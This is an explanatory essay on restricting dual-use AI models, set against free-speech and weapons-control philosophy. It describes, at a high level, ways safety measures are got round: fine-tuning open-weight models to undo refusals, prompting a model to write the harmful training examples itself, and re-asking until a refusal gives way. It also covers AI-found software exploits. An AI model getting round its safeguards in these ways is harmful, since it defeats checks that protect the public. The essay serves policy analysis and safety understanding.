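# Restricting what AI models say or restricting access to their weights and tools

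## Where a dual-use AI model can be restricted

A dual-use AI model is useful for both legitimate and seriously harmful purposes. For example, a model that can find security holes in software can help both the company that owns the software and an intruder. The term applies mainly to large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because a single model can write software, summarise scientific papers and help plan laboratory work.

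Developers and governments try to limit harm from dual-use models in two broad ways. Output restrictions limit what a model answers. For example, the developer may train it to refuse certain requests or add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Access restrictions limit who can obtain or use the model and which software or equipment it can operate. People disagree about whether output restrictions are justified when the model and its tools remain easy to access. Much of that disagreement depends on the technical matter of who holds the model.

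### Weights, and who holds them

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength. Training adjusts these numbers over billions or trillions of examples until the network makes fewer mistakes. The final numbers are the model's weights. They determine how the model turns a request into an answer, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. Copying the weights costs almost nothing compared with developing a leading system from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

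A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. Users send requests through a website or through an interface for their own programs (an API), but they never have the weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", which is slightly inaccurate because most developers who publish weights don't release the training data and training code. A developer can also choose an arrangement in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or hosting the model and letting customers adapt it.

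The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) studied open weights in 2024, and *Background*, a chapter of its report, describes what changes when a model's weights are released. Users can alter the model in ways its developer didn't plan. They can also run it on their own machines, which lets a hospital keep patient records on site but also lets anyone use the model without being monitored. The developer can no longer see what users do with the model or revoke their access. If a download site deletes the file, people who already have copies can still share them. Mistral AI released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point of control.

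The most important alteration here is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A clinic might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, which takes far less skill and computing power than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning can also alter safeguards, because trained refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. An attacker does not need to collect the examples, since the right prompts will get the safety-trained model to write them. Even fine-tuning on ordinary data can unintentionally weaken safeguards.

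A language model by itself only produces text. It can act when it is connected to tools, which are software or equipment it can operate, such as a code runner, a browser or a laboratory robot. A surrounding program passes the model's instructions to the tool and returns the result, the model uses that result to choose its next step, and the cycle repeats. Developers call a model set up this way an agent. Tools make the model more capable because it can test its guesses against real results, but they also allow a bad instruction to take effect without a person checking it first.

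### One request, from user to result

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced a model called Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff tested it on software security. They put a program and its source code in a container, a software environment cut off from the internet and other systems, and gave the model an instruction that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to test the guess, adding debugging code where that helped and repeating the process as needed. It finally reported either no bug or a bug with steps to reproduce it and a demonstration of how to exploit it. A separate run of the model then checked whether the bug was real and worth attention.

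In OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, this procedure found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

A maintainer and an intruder could both send that exact request, and the bug report would be as useful for building an attack as for writing a patch. Carlini and colleagues withheld most of their findings for this reason, since over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched.

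A dual-use model can be restricted at four points. The first is the release of its weights, before anyone makes a request. Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview, so an intruder could not run a private copy without stealing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no publicly confirmed case of such theft up to December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. The second point is the decision about whom to admit as a user. Anthropic admitted only a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, under a programme named Project Glasswing. Checking a user's identity, employer or purpose before granting a capability is called verified access, and a provider can best tell a maintainer from an intruder at this point.

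A provider can block a request or a reply, but it has to judge mostly by the words, which are the same for a maintainer and an intruder. The final point of restriction is the model's use of tools. In Anthropic's test, the model ran in a container where it could only crash a copy of the program. This precaution, known as sandboxing, keeps the model from attacking a live system, but it does not stop a person from reading the bug report and carrying out the attack by hand. Removing the code runner would restrict the model further, but it would also weaken the search for flaws, which would hurt the maintainer as much as the intruder.

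| Point of restriction | Who controls it on a hosted model | Who controls it on an open-weight model | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the weights | The developer, unless a government forbids release | The developer, until the day of release | Withholding is; release is not |
| Admission of the user | The provider, sometimes under government orders | Nobody, once copies circulate | Yes, on a hosted model |
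| The answer | The provider | Whoever runs the copy | Yes, and on an open-weight model the user can reverse it too |
| Action with a connected tool | Whoever runs the tool, which may be the provider or the customer | Whoever runs the tool | Yes, though an action already taken may be permanent |

Releasing the weights differs from the other points of restriction because a developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot recall published ones. Hosted access can be turned off and restored. In June 2026, Anthropic took its hosted model Fable 5 offline for every customer because of a US government order, then restored it worldwide about two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

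### What a refusal does on each kind of model

On a hosted model, an output restriction limits access to the capability. Users can reach the weights only through the provider, so if the provider blocks an answer, they can't get it from that model. Users still find jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model answer requests its safeguards should block, and customers allowed to fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes override its safeguards. But the provider can monitor for both, fix a gap for all users at once, and close accounts.

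On an open-weight model, a trained refusal is a default that anyone holding the weights can change. Safety classifiers, monitoring and user bans are even weaker, because they work only while the developer controls the interface between user and model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that safeguards barely hindered its testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but the testers got their answers by asking again a few times, without changing the weights.

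Default safeguards have some effect because many users lack the skill or motive to remove them. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues think the risk from fine-tuning them lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But they also note that one competent team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to download.

Citing dual-use risks, Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. The company first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings, then opened hosted access more widely, and finally published the full weights. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could still refuse a user, filter an answer or withdraw the model. *Open-weight models*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks such systems, includes an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working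 attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

Deciding whether to restrict a hosted model's answers means weighing the harm that refusals prevent against the burden on the legitimate users they turn away. For an open-weight model, the first question is whether refusals prevent any misuse, and by whom.

Both questions depend on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task beyond what other available means allow. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one by morning. This suggests large uplift, although nobody measured how the same engineers would have done without the model. Both questions also depend on substitution, which is when a blocked user gets equivalent help from another source. AISI estimated that the leading open-weight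 models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability, and Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months, so a user refused by the best hosted model may have no equivalent model to download for about half a year.

### Restriction by a company and by a government

Companies and governments can both restrict a model at any of the four points. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview by choosing which partners could use it. Chinese regulations restrict outputs by forbidding those that incite secession or damage the national image. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lists measures the US government could take on weights and access, including bans on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and limits on hosted access.

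A company's refusal and a government's ban need different justifications. A company that declines to answer a question or serve a customer is deciding what to sell. It may owe its customers a reason, but it doesn't need anyone's permission, and a customer who dislikes the decision can try a competitor if there is one. US law protects some such choices. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court majority treated social media companies' moderation decisions much like the judgment of newspaper editors. A government that forbids the same answer stops every provider in its jurisdiction from giving it, and can punish those who disobey. It therefore needs legal authority, evidence of serious harm, and a rule no wider than the harm requires. How strictly the US Constitution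 limits such a ban depends on whether model weights and outputs count as speech, which lawyers dispute.

The order that took Fable 5 offline was hard to apply narrowly. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports an objection from Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, who reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risk that other public models, some of them Chinese, did not also pose.

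In other cases, it is unclear whether the company or the state imposed the restriction. In late June, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers, each approved by the administration. A few weeks earlier, an executive order had described developers' participation in government vetting as voluntary. "No law. No process. No oversight," said Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress. In July CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration had begun choosing which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official told CNBC that it does not provide approvals for releases. If the state made the choice, it must justify the restriction as it would any other state restriction, even if a company carried it out. Customers left off the list then could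 not easily tell whether to object to OpenAI or to the White House.

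## When harm justifies restricting speech and information

A government has to cite serious harm to justify banning an AI model's answer. Most philosophers of free speech would add that it matters how the words cause the harm. A pamphlet can lead to a killing by persuading readers that someone deserves to die, or by telling a reader who already wants that person dead how to get into their house. The classic defences of free speech mainly concern persuasion, whereas dual-use information mostly causes harm by helping people do what they already want to do.

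### Mill's harm principle and the corn dealer

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the harm principle in *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may use force against a competent adult only "to prevent harm to others", and never just for the person's own good or because others disapprove. Mill didn't think harm to others always justified interference. Someone who wins a post in a crowded profession harms the losing candidates, but he thought society should allow it.

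A lot of speech does some harm, so the harm principle alone would permit a lot of censorship. Mill therefore defended speech separately, arguing that people who suppress an opinion may be suppressing the truth, and that even a true belief turns into dogma when nobody may attack it. Howard, in *Freedom of Speech*, a survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reads this defence as a partial exception to the harm principle, under which society should tolerate plenty of harmful speech. Riley (2005), in *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression*, compares it to Mill's view of trade, in that speech affects other people, so society may regulate it but usually does best to leave it alone. On either reading, Mill's defence depends on the benefits of discussion.

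Corn dealers bought and resold grain, and hungry people blamed them for the price of bread. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, Mill held that a newspaper should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the same opinion may deserve punishment when someone delivers it to "an excited mob assembled before the house of a corn-dealer". Unlike newspaper readers, the mob has no time to hear the dealer's side. The US Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), under which a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

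Timing matters much less for instructions. If the newspaper printed a reliable way to open the corn dealer's locks, months of discussion would not refute it. Discussion might usefully prompt the dealer to buy better locks, but Mill had a different benefit in mind when he defended the clash of opinions. His discussion of the sale of poisons is closer to the problem, though it concerns objects rather than information.

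### Scanlon's line between reasons and means

Mill's defence depends on a factual claim about what free discussion achieves. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon looked for something firmer in "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972). His "Millian Principle", which Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, quotes in full, names two kinds of harm that a state may not use to justify a legal restriction on expression:

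- the harm people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs because of what someone said;
- the harm that follows when people act on what someone said, if the speech contributed merely by leading them to believe that the act was worth performing.

The principle limits the justifications a state may give for restricting speech, rather than listing kinds of speech that are immune. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 21* (2012), a set of teaching notes on Scanlon's paper, points out that the same words can be protected from one kind of interference but not another. For example, a state may move a street meeting because the crowd is blocking the road, but it may not break up the meeting because the speaker might convince people to dodge the draft.

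Scanlon's argument for the principle goes roughly as follows:

1. A state is legitimate only if its citizens can accept its authority while still seeing themselves as equal, autonomous and rational.
2. Autonomous people decide for themselves what to believe and which reasons for acting are good ones.
3. A state that keeps an argument from its citizens because they might find it convincing takes that decision away from them.
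4. Autonomous citizens therefore could not grant a state this power, even though they know that they will sometimes believe false things and act badly as a result.

Citizens can still let the state forbid the harmful acts themselves and punish people who commit them. Scanlon's notion of autonomy is undemanding enough to allow this, because a person forced to obey a law can continue to think it is a bad one.

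Scanlon then imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers how anyone could make nerve gas in an ordinary kitchen. He thought a state could clearly stop the inventor from printing the recipe on handbills or broadcasting it on television, just as it could stop the inventor from handing out free samples in aerosol cans. Either act would make everyone less safe by giving most citizens the power to kill each other, and Scanlon didn't think it mattered that one of them consists of words.

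Scanlon used the example of a bank robbery to explain why a recipe should get less protection than an argument for murder. Suppose one adult tells another to rob a bank and argues that banks deserve it. Scanlon held that the law should not make the adviser answer for the robbery, but that it could if the adviser also supplied tools or crucial information about the bank. Someone who acts on an argument has weighed it and accepted it, so the adviser's contribution is "superseded by the agent's own judgment". This does not apply to the combination of the safe, because the robber may have decided on the robbery long before learning it and could not have opened the safe by judgment alone. If the state keeps the combination secret, everyone remains as free as before to decide whether robbing banks is a good idea, which is the decision that step 3 is about.

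The distinction is harder to apply in other cases than in the case of the safe. The MIT notes raise the question of how to treat telling the robber that a particular bank has lax security, which makes robbing it both easier and more attractive. One workable test is whether the information would help someone who had already decided to commit the crime. Unlike a lecture on the wickedness of bankers, news of lax security would help, but so would a road map or a chemistry textbook. Scanlon's distinction therefore removes one objection to restricting speech that provides means, without showing that any particular restriction is a good idea. Godfrey-Smith, who defends a lighter version of the 1972 view, thinks it notable that Scanlon needed "some footwork" to deal with the nerve gas example at all.

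Scanlon gave up the argument from autonomy within a decade. In *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979), he observed that the Millian Principle would rule out laws against deceptive advertising, because the harm they prevent is customers' false beliefs. He also asked why a society should accept "unlimited costs" just because they are of these particular kinds. His new theory began with the interests of three groups: speakers, who want to reach an audience; audiences, who want access to information and opinion; and bystanders, who have to live with the consequences. Judging a restriction means asking how important these interests are in the case at hand and whether the power to restrict would threaten them.

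In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, Scanlon (2011) still applies the old principle to political speech, denying that a government may restrict such speech on the ground that it will lead citizens to false beliefs. People have a strong interest in making up their own minds about politics, and a government with that power would clearly threaten that interest. A law against false advertising poses no such threat and may even help customers decide.

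The revised theory gives the nerve-gas recipe no more protection, because hardly any listener needs it and every bystander has reason to fear it. The revision matters more for information that many people can put to good use. Under the 1972 theory, the main question was whether the speaker was giving reasons or means, and a listener who wanted the means for a lawful purpose was given no special weight. Under the 1979 revision, that listener's interest counts directly. It would count even if an AI model's answer turned out not to be anyone's speech, because the listener would need the information just as much.

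Godfrey-Smith has a practical worry about this approach, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case and he doesn't much trust the people who would do it. That is a reason for firm rules about political argument, which officials have obvious motives to suppress. The concern matters less for a nerve-gas recipe, though governments have used secrecy to avoid embarrassment as well as danger.

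### The intervening agent

The bank robbery example illustrates a more general argument about intervening agents, people who cause harm by freely choosing to act on someone else's words. The recipe on the inventor's handbill can kill only if a reader decides to make the gas and use it. According to the argument, that reader is the one responsible, and the law can threaten, catch and punish them. Restricting the inventor would also keep the recipe from every reader who was merely curious.

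The argument is stronger as a defence of persuasion than of instructions, partly because protecting persuasion means treating listeners as adults who can hear a bad argument without acting on it. In both cases a poisoner must still choose to act before the words lead to harm, but only a recipe gives the poisoner an ability they lacked.

Critics reply that two people can be fully responsible for the same crime. Someone who hires a killer is no less guilty because the killer could have refused. The MIT notes challenge Scanlon on this point by questioning whether a person who talks someone into a robbery is really less responsible than the getaway driver.

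Jeffrey Howard, the political theorist who wrote the encyclopedia survey, takes this reply furthest. *Should we ban dangerous speech?* (Howard, 2018) begins with Dylann Roof, who shot nine people dead at a historically black church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015 and left a manifesto that traced his views to a white-supremacist website. Howard uses "dangerous speech" to mean speech that risks inspiring listeners to commit criminal violence. *Dangerous Speech* (Howard, 2019) argues that people have a moral duty not to endanger others in this way, and that the listener's free choice does not cancel the duty. A later article by Howard adds that encouraging violence against innocent people wrongs them whether or not anyone then attacks them. Robert Amdur's old objection to the appeal to autonomy seems right: autonomous people want to hear different views, but they also want not to be murdered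 by someone whom a speaker has incited.

If Howard is right, Scanlon's principle protects too much persuasion. We don't need to settle that to decide about dual-use instructions. Anyone who accepts a duty not to inspire a stranger to violence should also accept a duty not to give a stranger the means to commit it. Scanlon accepted this duty too, although in 1972 he rejected a legal duty not to inspire violence.

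It is hard to set a limit on responsibility for other people's crimes. If people were responsible for everything others freely chose to do with what they taught them, a chemistry teacher would be responsible for any pupil who later used the lessons to poison someone. Responsibility depends partly on how foreseeable the crime was, how much the information contributed to it, and what else people use the information for. A teacher who answers a pupil's question about how to poison a particular relative is more responsible for the poisoning than one who only taught the ordinary syllabus.

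Even a clear moral duty doesn't settle what the law should be. Howard's survey separates the burden on the wrongful speaker, who may deserve some of it, from the burden on everyone else. Laws are often vague and officials make mistakes, so careful people keep quiet about things they have a right to say. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and the usual remedy is to write the law narrowly, so that it leaves some harmful speech legal. Developers of AI safety classifiers often do the opposite, blocking some requests that are probably harmless to miss fewer dangerous ones, which puts more of the burden of error on lawful users.

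### Weighing gravity, probability and value

Mill's principle gives little guidance when harm is only possible, as it is with almost all dual-use information. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg addressed this problem in *Harm to Others* (1984). He started from the presumption that "liberty should be the norm; coercion always needs some special justification." His rules of thumb for legislators included that the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be to justify a ban. He also had legislators weigh the risk, which combines gravity and probability, against the value of the conduct to the person who wants to engage in it and to everybody else.

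Feinberg gave no formula, but a little arithmetic shows how these rules apply to information. Let H be the gravity of the harm, p₁ its probability if the information is published, and p₀ its probability if it isn't. Publication then adds an expected harm of

(p₁ − p₀) × H

and a ban makes sense only if this is greater than the value that lawful readers would lose, plus whatever the ban costs in enforcement, chilling effects and abuse. Suppose that an attack would kill 100,000 people and that publishing a recipe would raise its probability from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Publication would cost 100 lives in expectation, a strong reason for a ban even though an attack remains very unlikely. Now suppose that the same recipe is already in most university libraries. The difference between p₁ and p₀ shrinks almost to nothing, and so does the case for the ban, although the gas is as deadly as ever.

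The arithmetic also weakens the argument from intervening agents, because a large audience is more predictable than any one person in it. If one viewer in a million would use a recipe to try to kill someone, and ten million people see it on television, about ten can be expected to try. If viewers decide independently, the chance that none would is about 1 in 22,000. Each of the ten would choose freely, but the broadcaster could still foresee that some viewers would make that choice.

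For crimes that nobody has yet committed, the probabilities p₁ and p₀ are guesses, and an official who makes H large enough can justify banning almost anything with a nonzero chance of causing harm. It helps to require evidence for the difference between p₁ and p₀, which means finding out what criminals can already learn and do. It also helps to count large potential benefits as well as large potential harms, because research that could help someone start an epidemic may also help doctors stop one.

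### Instructions in American courts

The fullest legal treatment of the problem is *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) by Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA. A notice for one of his talks (Stanford CIS, 2004) defines crime-facilitating speech as any communication that, intentionally or not, conveys information that makes it easier or safer for some listeners to commit crimes and certain other harms, or to get away with them. The category is very wide because it includes unintentional help. The article's examples include bomb-making textbooks, realistic thrillers, reports of security flaws in operating systems, and newspaper stories that name a witness. They also include advice on avoiding a tax audit, which is useful both to cheats and to honest taxpayers who want to save themselves trouble. Volokh prints the addresses of some crime-facilitating websites in his footnotes, reasoning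 that anyone could find them with an obvious search, so the article gives criminals no real help.

When Volokh wrote, the Supreme Court had never squarely ruled on the general question, and lower courts had ruled both ways. One federal appeals court refused to stop the publication of manuals that helped people make keys for certain locks from the serial numbers on the outside. In another case, prosecutors asked a court to reverse the conviction of Bret McDanel, who had disclosed a flaw in a company's software. They conceded they had not shown that he meant to help intruders rather than get the flaw fixed.

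*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) best fits Scanlon's distinction. In 1993 the contract killer James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Perry had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and followed much of its advice. The victims' families sued the publisher. A US federal appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not shield the publisher from liability for aiding and abetting the murders. *Hit Man* supplied the means of murder in great detail, and its lawful uses were mostly research for novels and idle curiosity. But the publisher had taken the unusual step of conceding, for the purposes of the ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book and knew that they would. The decision is therefore a much weaker guide to cases where the publisher has no such intent.

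The publisher settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book. A few years later, Volokh told an audience at Harvard that a Google search turned up about eight copies, according to the Berkman Center's *Volokh Speaks on Crime-Facilitating Speech*. The families won compensation and other publishers received a warning, but the lawsuit did little to keep the instructions from future killers.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from unclassified material and interviews, and wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article. He accepted that it probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes the resources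 of a state, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He wrote that wrongly allowing publication could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

This is Feinberg's weighing applied to an enormous harm and a small, uncertain difference in its probability. About six months later, a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing much the same information. The government dropped the case and *The Progressive* ran the article. The outcome shows how quickly a justification of this kind can disappear, but it doesn't prove that the judge was wrong in March, when the information was harder to find. Scanlon's distinction is also harder to apply here than in the nerve gas example, because Morland was using technical details as evidence in a political argument.

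Congress took another approach in 1999 with 18 U.S.C. 842(p), a law on teaching people to make explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction. The law makes it a crime to distribute instructions intending that someone use them for a federal crime of violence, or to give them to a particular person knowing that this person intends to use them that way. Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website, pleaded guilty in 2002 under the intent provision.

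The great merit of this law is that it requires intent or knowledge, so it does not threaten chemistry teachers or demolition engineers. But it also misses a good deal of harmful speech. Instructions do the same damage whether their author is malicious, careless or showing off, and guilty people can hide the state of mind that prosecutors must prove. Volokh discusses these difficulties and the danger of guessing at a speaker's purpose. A company whose AI model answers a stranger's question would seldom have the required intent or knowledge.

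Volokh would protect crime-facilitating speech with three main exceptions. First, the law may punish speakers who address a few people they know are likely to use the information for a crime. *Recommended Reading*, a Freedom to Tinker blog post on his article, quotes this exception. Second, the law may restrict facts that have almost no lawful use, such as other people's passwords. Third, it may restrict information that helps people commit extraordinarily severe harms, such as nuclear or biological attacks. Most reports of software flaws would stay legal. The hydrogen-bomb article might fall under the third exception. *Hit Man* doesn't fit any of the exceptions neatly, because the publisher sold it to the general public, it had some innocent readers, and murder isn't mass destruction.

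The law has changed since then but remains unclear. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception* describes how, in 2006, the Supreme Court began to revive an old First Amendment exception for speech integral to a crime. An accomplice's private instructions easily fit that description, but it is much less obvious that a publication for strangers does.

### The bird flu papers

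Courts mostly have to choose between allowing a publication and punishing or banning it. In 2011 a US advisory board proposed an intermediate option for two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Two research teams had made altered forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers usually use as a model for humans. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*.

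In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need would get the full versions privately. The proposal drew roughly the same line as Scanlon. The public would learn that H5N1 could probably adapt to spread between mammals, which bears on whether governments should stockpile vaccines or fund such experiments at all. Giving the methods only to vetted people was meant to keep them from others while sparing lawful users most of the burden.

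Many flu researchers objected that the details mattered for public health. Laboratories in countries where the virus was circulating needed to know which mutations to look for in poultry, and an American committee would not have known to include all of these laboratories on a list of approved recipients. Nobody had settled who would vet recipients or how to prevent leaks once hundreds of people had the papers. US rules on exports and on public access to government records made restricted sharing even harder. In February 2012, a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

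The advisory board then looked at revised manuscripts and changed its mind in March, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending the revised paper abroad, and he did so under protest.

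The episode is weaker evidence against redaction than people sometimes claim. The board changed its recommendation partly because the revised papers made the danger look smaller. In his, Fouchier now stressed that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. Six members still wanted to hold back the details of his work. The practical failure was that the board had recommended vetted access for papers that were nearly ready to print, when no system for it existed. If one had already been running, with foreign laboratories enrolled, the public health objection would have been much weaker.

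### What a restriction on information has to show

These arguments and cases support four requirements for a restriction on information: serious harm, a real increase in its likelihood, a specific target, and little loss to listeners. They apply most strictly to governments, since Scanlon's 1972 argument is about the authority of states. Godfrey-Smith would extend the underlying concern to institutional rules and social norms. That seems right for AI companies at least when every leading provider refuses the same question, because a person with a good reason to ask it would be about as badly off as under a ban.

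The harm has to be serious because restricting information to prevent it also deprives innocent listeners. For most crimes, the state can leave the information unrestricted and punish the criminal, so the argument from intervening agents is still persuasive. The argument fails for mass killing because punishment comes too late to help much and the attacker may not expect to survive.

Likelihood here means how much the information raises the chance of harm. A government that wants to restrict a recipe should be able to explain who could use it, what skills and materials they would still lack, and where else they could find it. It should also recheck those answers later, as the Wisconsin case shows.

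A restriction should cover only information that gives people usable means of causing harm, such as a procedure for making nerve gas, and not an explanation of why the gas kills. It should also be clear enough for a careful person to know what it covers. In *R v. Oakes* (1986), Canada's Supreme Court required that a law limiting a basic freedom impair it "as little as possible". A ban on a few synthesis procedures might pass that test, but a ban on "dangerous chemistry" would fail.

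Limiting the loss to listeners is often the hardest requirement to meet, because the specific details that make a text useful to an attacker are usually the ones a professional needs. A virologist can't do much with a paper that leaves out its methods, and a software maintainer can't fix a flaw knowing only that it exists. Publishing the details puts the public at risk, while withholding them from everyone deprives professionals of information they need. Giving the details only to people whose need has been checked can reduce both problems, provided the checks are fair and quick enough for people to use.

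## When harm justifies restricting dangerous objects

The bird flu board had no system for giving risky material only to people with a good reason to want it. Shops and governments have much more experience doing this with physical goods. In chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, Mill asked what the state may do about poisons, which most customers bought for lawful purposes and a few bought for murder. He thought a ban would wrong the buyer more than the shopkeeper, because society may regulate trade, but a law that makes something hard to get interferes with everyone who has a use for it.

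### Mill's poison register

Mill agreed that a government may prevent crimes as well as punish them. But he distrusted the power to prevent, because officials could truthfully say that almost any freedom makes some crime easier. If people bought poison only to commit murder, he would have supported a ban. But people also bought it for useful purposes, so a ban meant to stop murderers would also stop everyone else.

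Mill then considered milder measures. He thought the state could require a warning label on poison, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. But he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for lawful uses. Elsewhere in the chapter, he wrote that a higher price amounts to a prohibition for anyone who can't afford it.

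Mill preferred what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham called "preappointed evidence", which the law has people create in advance in case of a later dispute, such as a contract signed in front of witnesses. A seller of poison would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and exactly what the buyer took and how much. The seller would also ask what the poison was for and record the answer. A buyer without a prescription might have to bring a third person. Mill expected such rules to stop hardly anyone from buying poison, but to make it much harder to misuse it "without detection".

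Mill's proposed rules for selling poison apply only at the sale. Once the buyer leaves, nobody supervises how they use the poison, and they can use it for any lawful purpose, including one they didn't mention. Mill didn't ask the seller to judge whether the stated purpose was good, although he thought anyone who saw a person evidently preparing to commit a crime could intervene.

A register of buyers deters only people who are afraid of being caught. It is a reasonable precaution against someone who wants to poison a relative for an inheritance, but it does little to stop an attacker who expects to die or gives a false name. It also can't undo a death.

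### Guns and the probability of misuse

The fullest modern argument about dangerous objects is the American one about guns. LaFollette's *Gun Control* (2000) starts by separating the question of which guns private citizens may own from the question of what conditions the state may attach to owning them. A person could consistently want few bans and strict conditions.

LaFollette calls an object inherently dangerous if we can predict from its nature or design, without statistics, that it will cause harm. Guns qualify because their makers designed them to injure and threaten, and keep redesigning them to do it better. Cars kill many people too, but engineers try to make them safer, and deaths per mile in the United States had fallen by 75% since the 1950s. The National Rifle Association's slogan is that guns don't kill people, people do. LaFollette replies that the same could be said of tactical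 nuclear warheads.

The joke is a good reply to anyone who thinks an object's design never matters, but it doesn't show how much the state may restrict guns. LaFollette admits that inherent danger alone might justify only a minimal register. Design is also a poor guide to the danger of dual-use goods, since a cleaning chemical can be used in a bomb even though it wasn't designed for that. The case for restricting such goods has to rest on the probability of misuse.

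Huemer (2003), in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, thinks this probability is too low to justify a ban. Owning a gun hurts nobody until someone separately decides to shoot, and the law doesn't usually forbid things merely because they make a later crime easier. About 77 million Americans owned guns, roughly two thousand times the number who died from gunshots each year. Huemer adds that in the 75 largest US counties in 1988, over 89% of adult murderers already had adult criminal records.

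LaFollette answers by comparing guns with drunk driving. Most drunk drivers get home without an accident, so any one trip is only risky, but a law that let everyone drive drunk would certainly kill people. Like a broadcaster with millions of viewers, a government can foresee deaths that no individual owner could. That seems right, so the separate decision doesn't settle the matter. Huemer's figure on criminal records still suggests that the risk is concentrated in a group the state can partly identify, but this supports checking buyers more than it supports leaving guns unrestricted. Checks have limits too, since by LaFollette's account thieves took at least half a million guns a year in the United States.

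### What lawful owners lose, and what criminals use instead

LaFollette and Huemer both think the state needs a good reason to take people's guns, but they disagree about how strong that reason must be. LaFollette defines a fundamental interest as something people need for a good life whatever else they want. He counts free speech as one because speaking and listening are part of living well, but he sees a gun as only a means to other things. Huemer replies that shooting is a way of life for many owners, and that guns protect people's most basic interest, staying alive.

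Huemer cites survey estimates of between 760,000 and 3.6 million defensive gun uses a year in the United States. LaFollette doubts such figures because surveys tend to overestimate how often rare events happen. One of the best-known surveys reached about 5,000 households, and about 50 of them (1%) reported using a gun in self-defence in the past year. If only 5 really had, the 45 mistaken or boastful answers would have inflated the national estimate tenfold.

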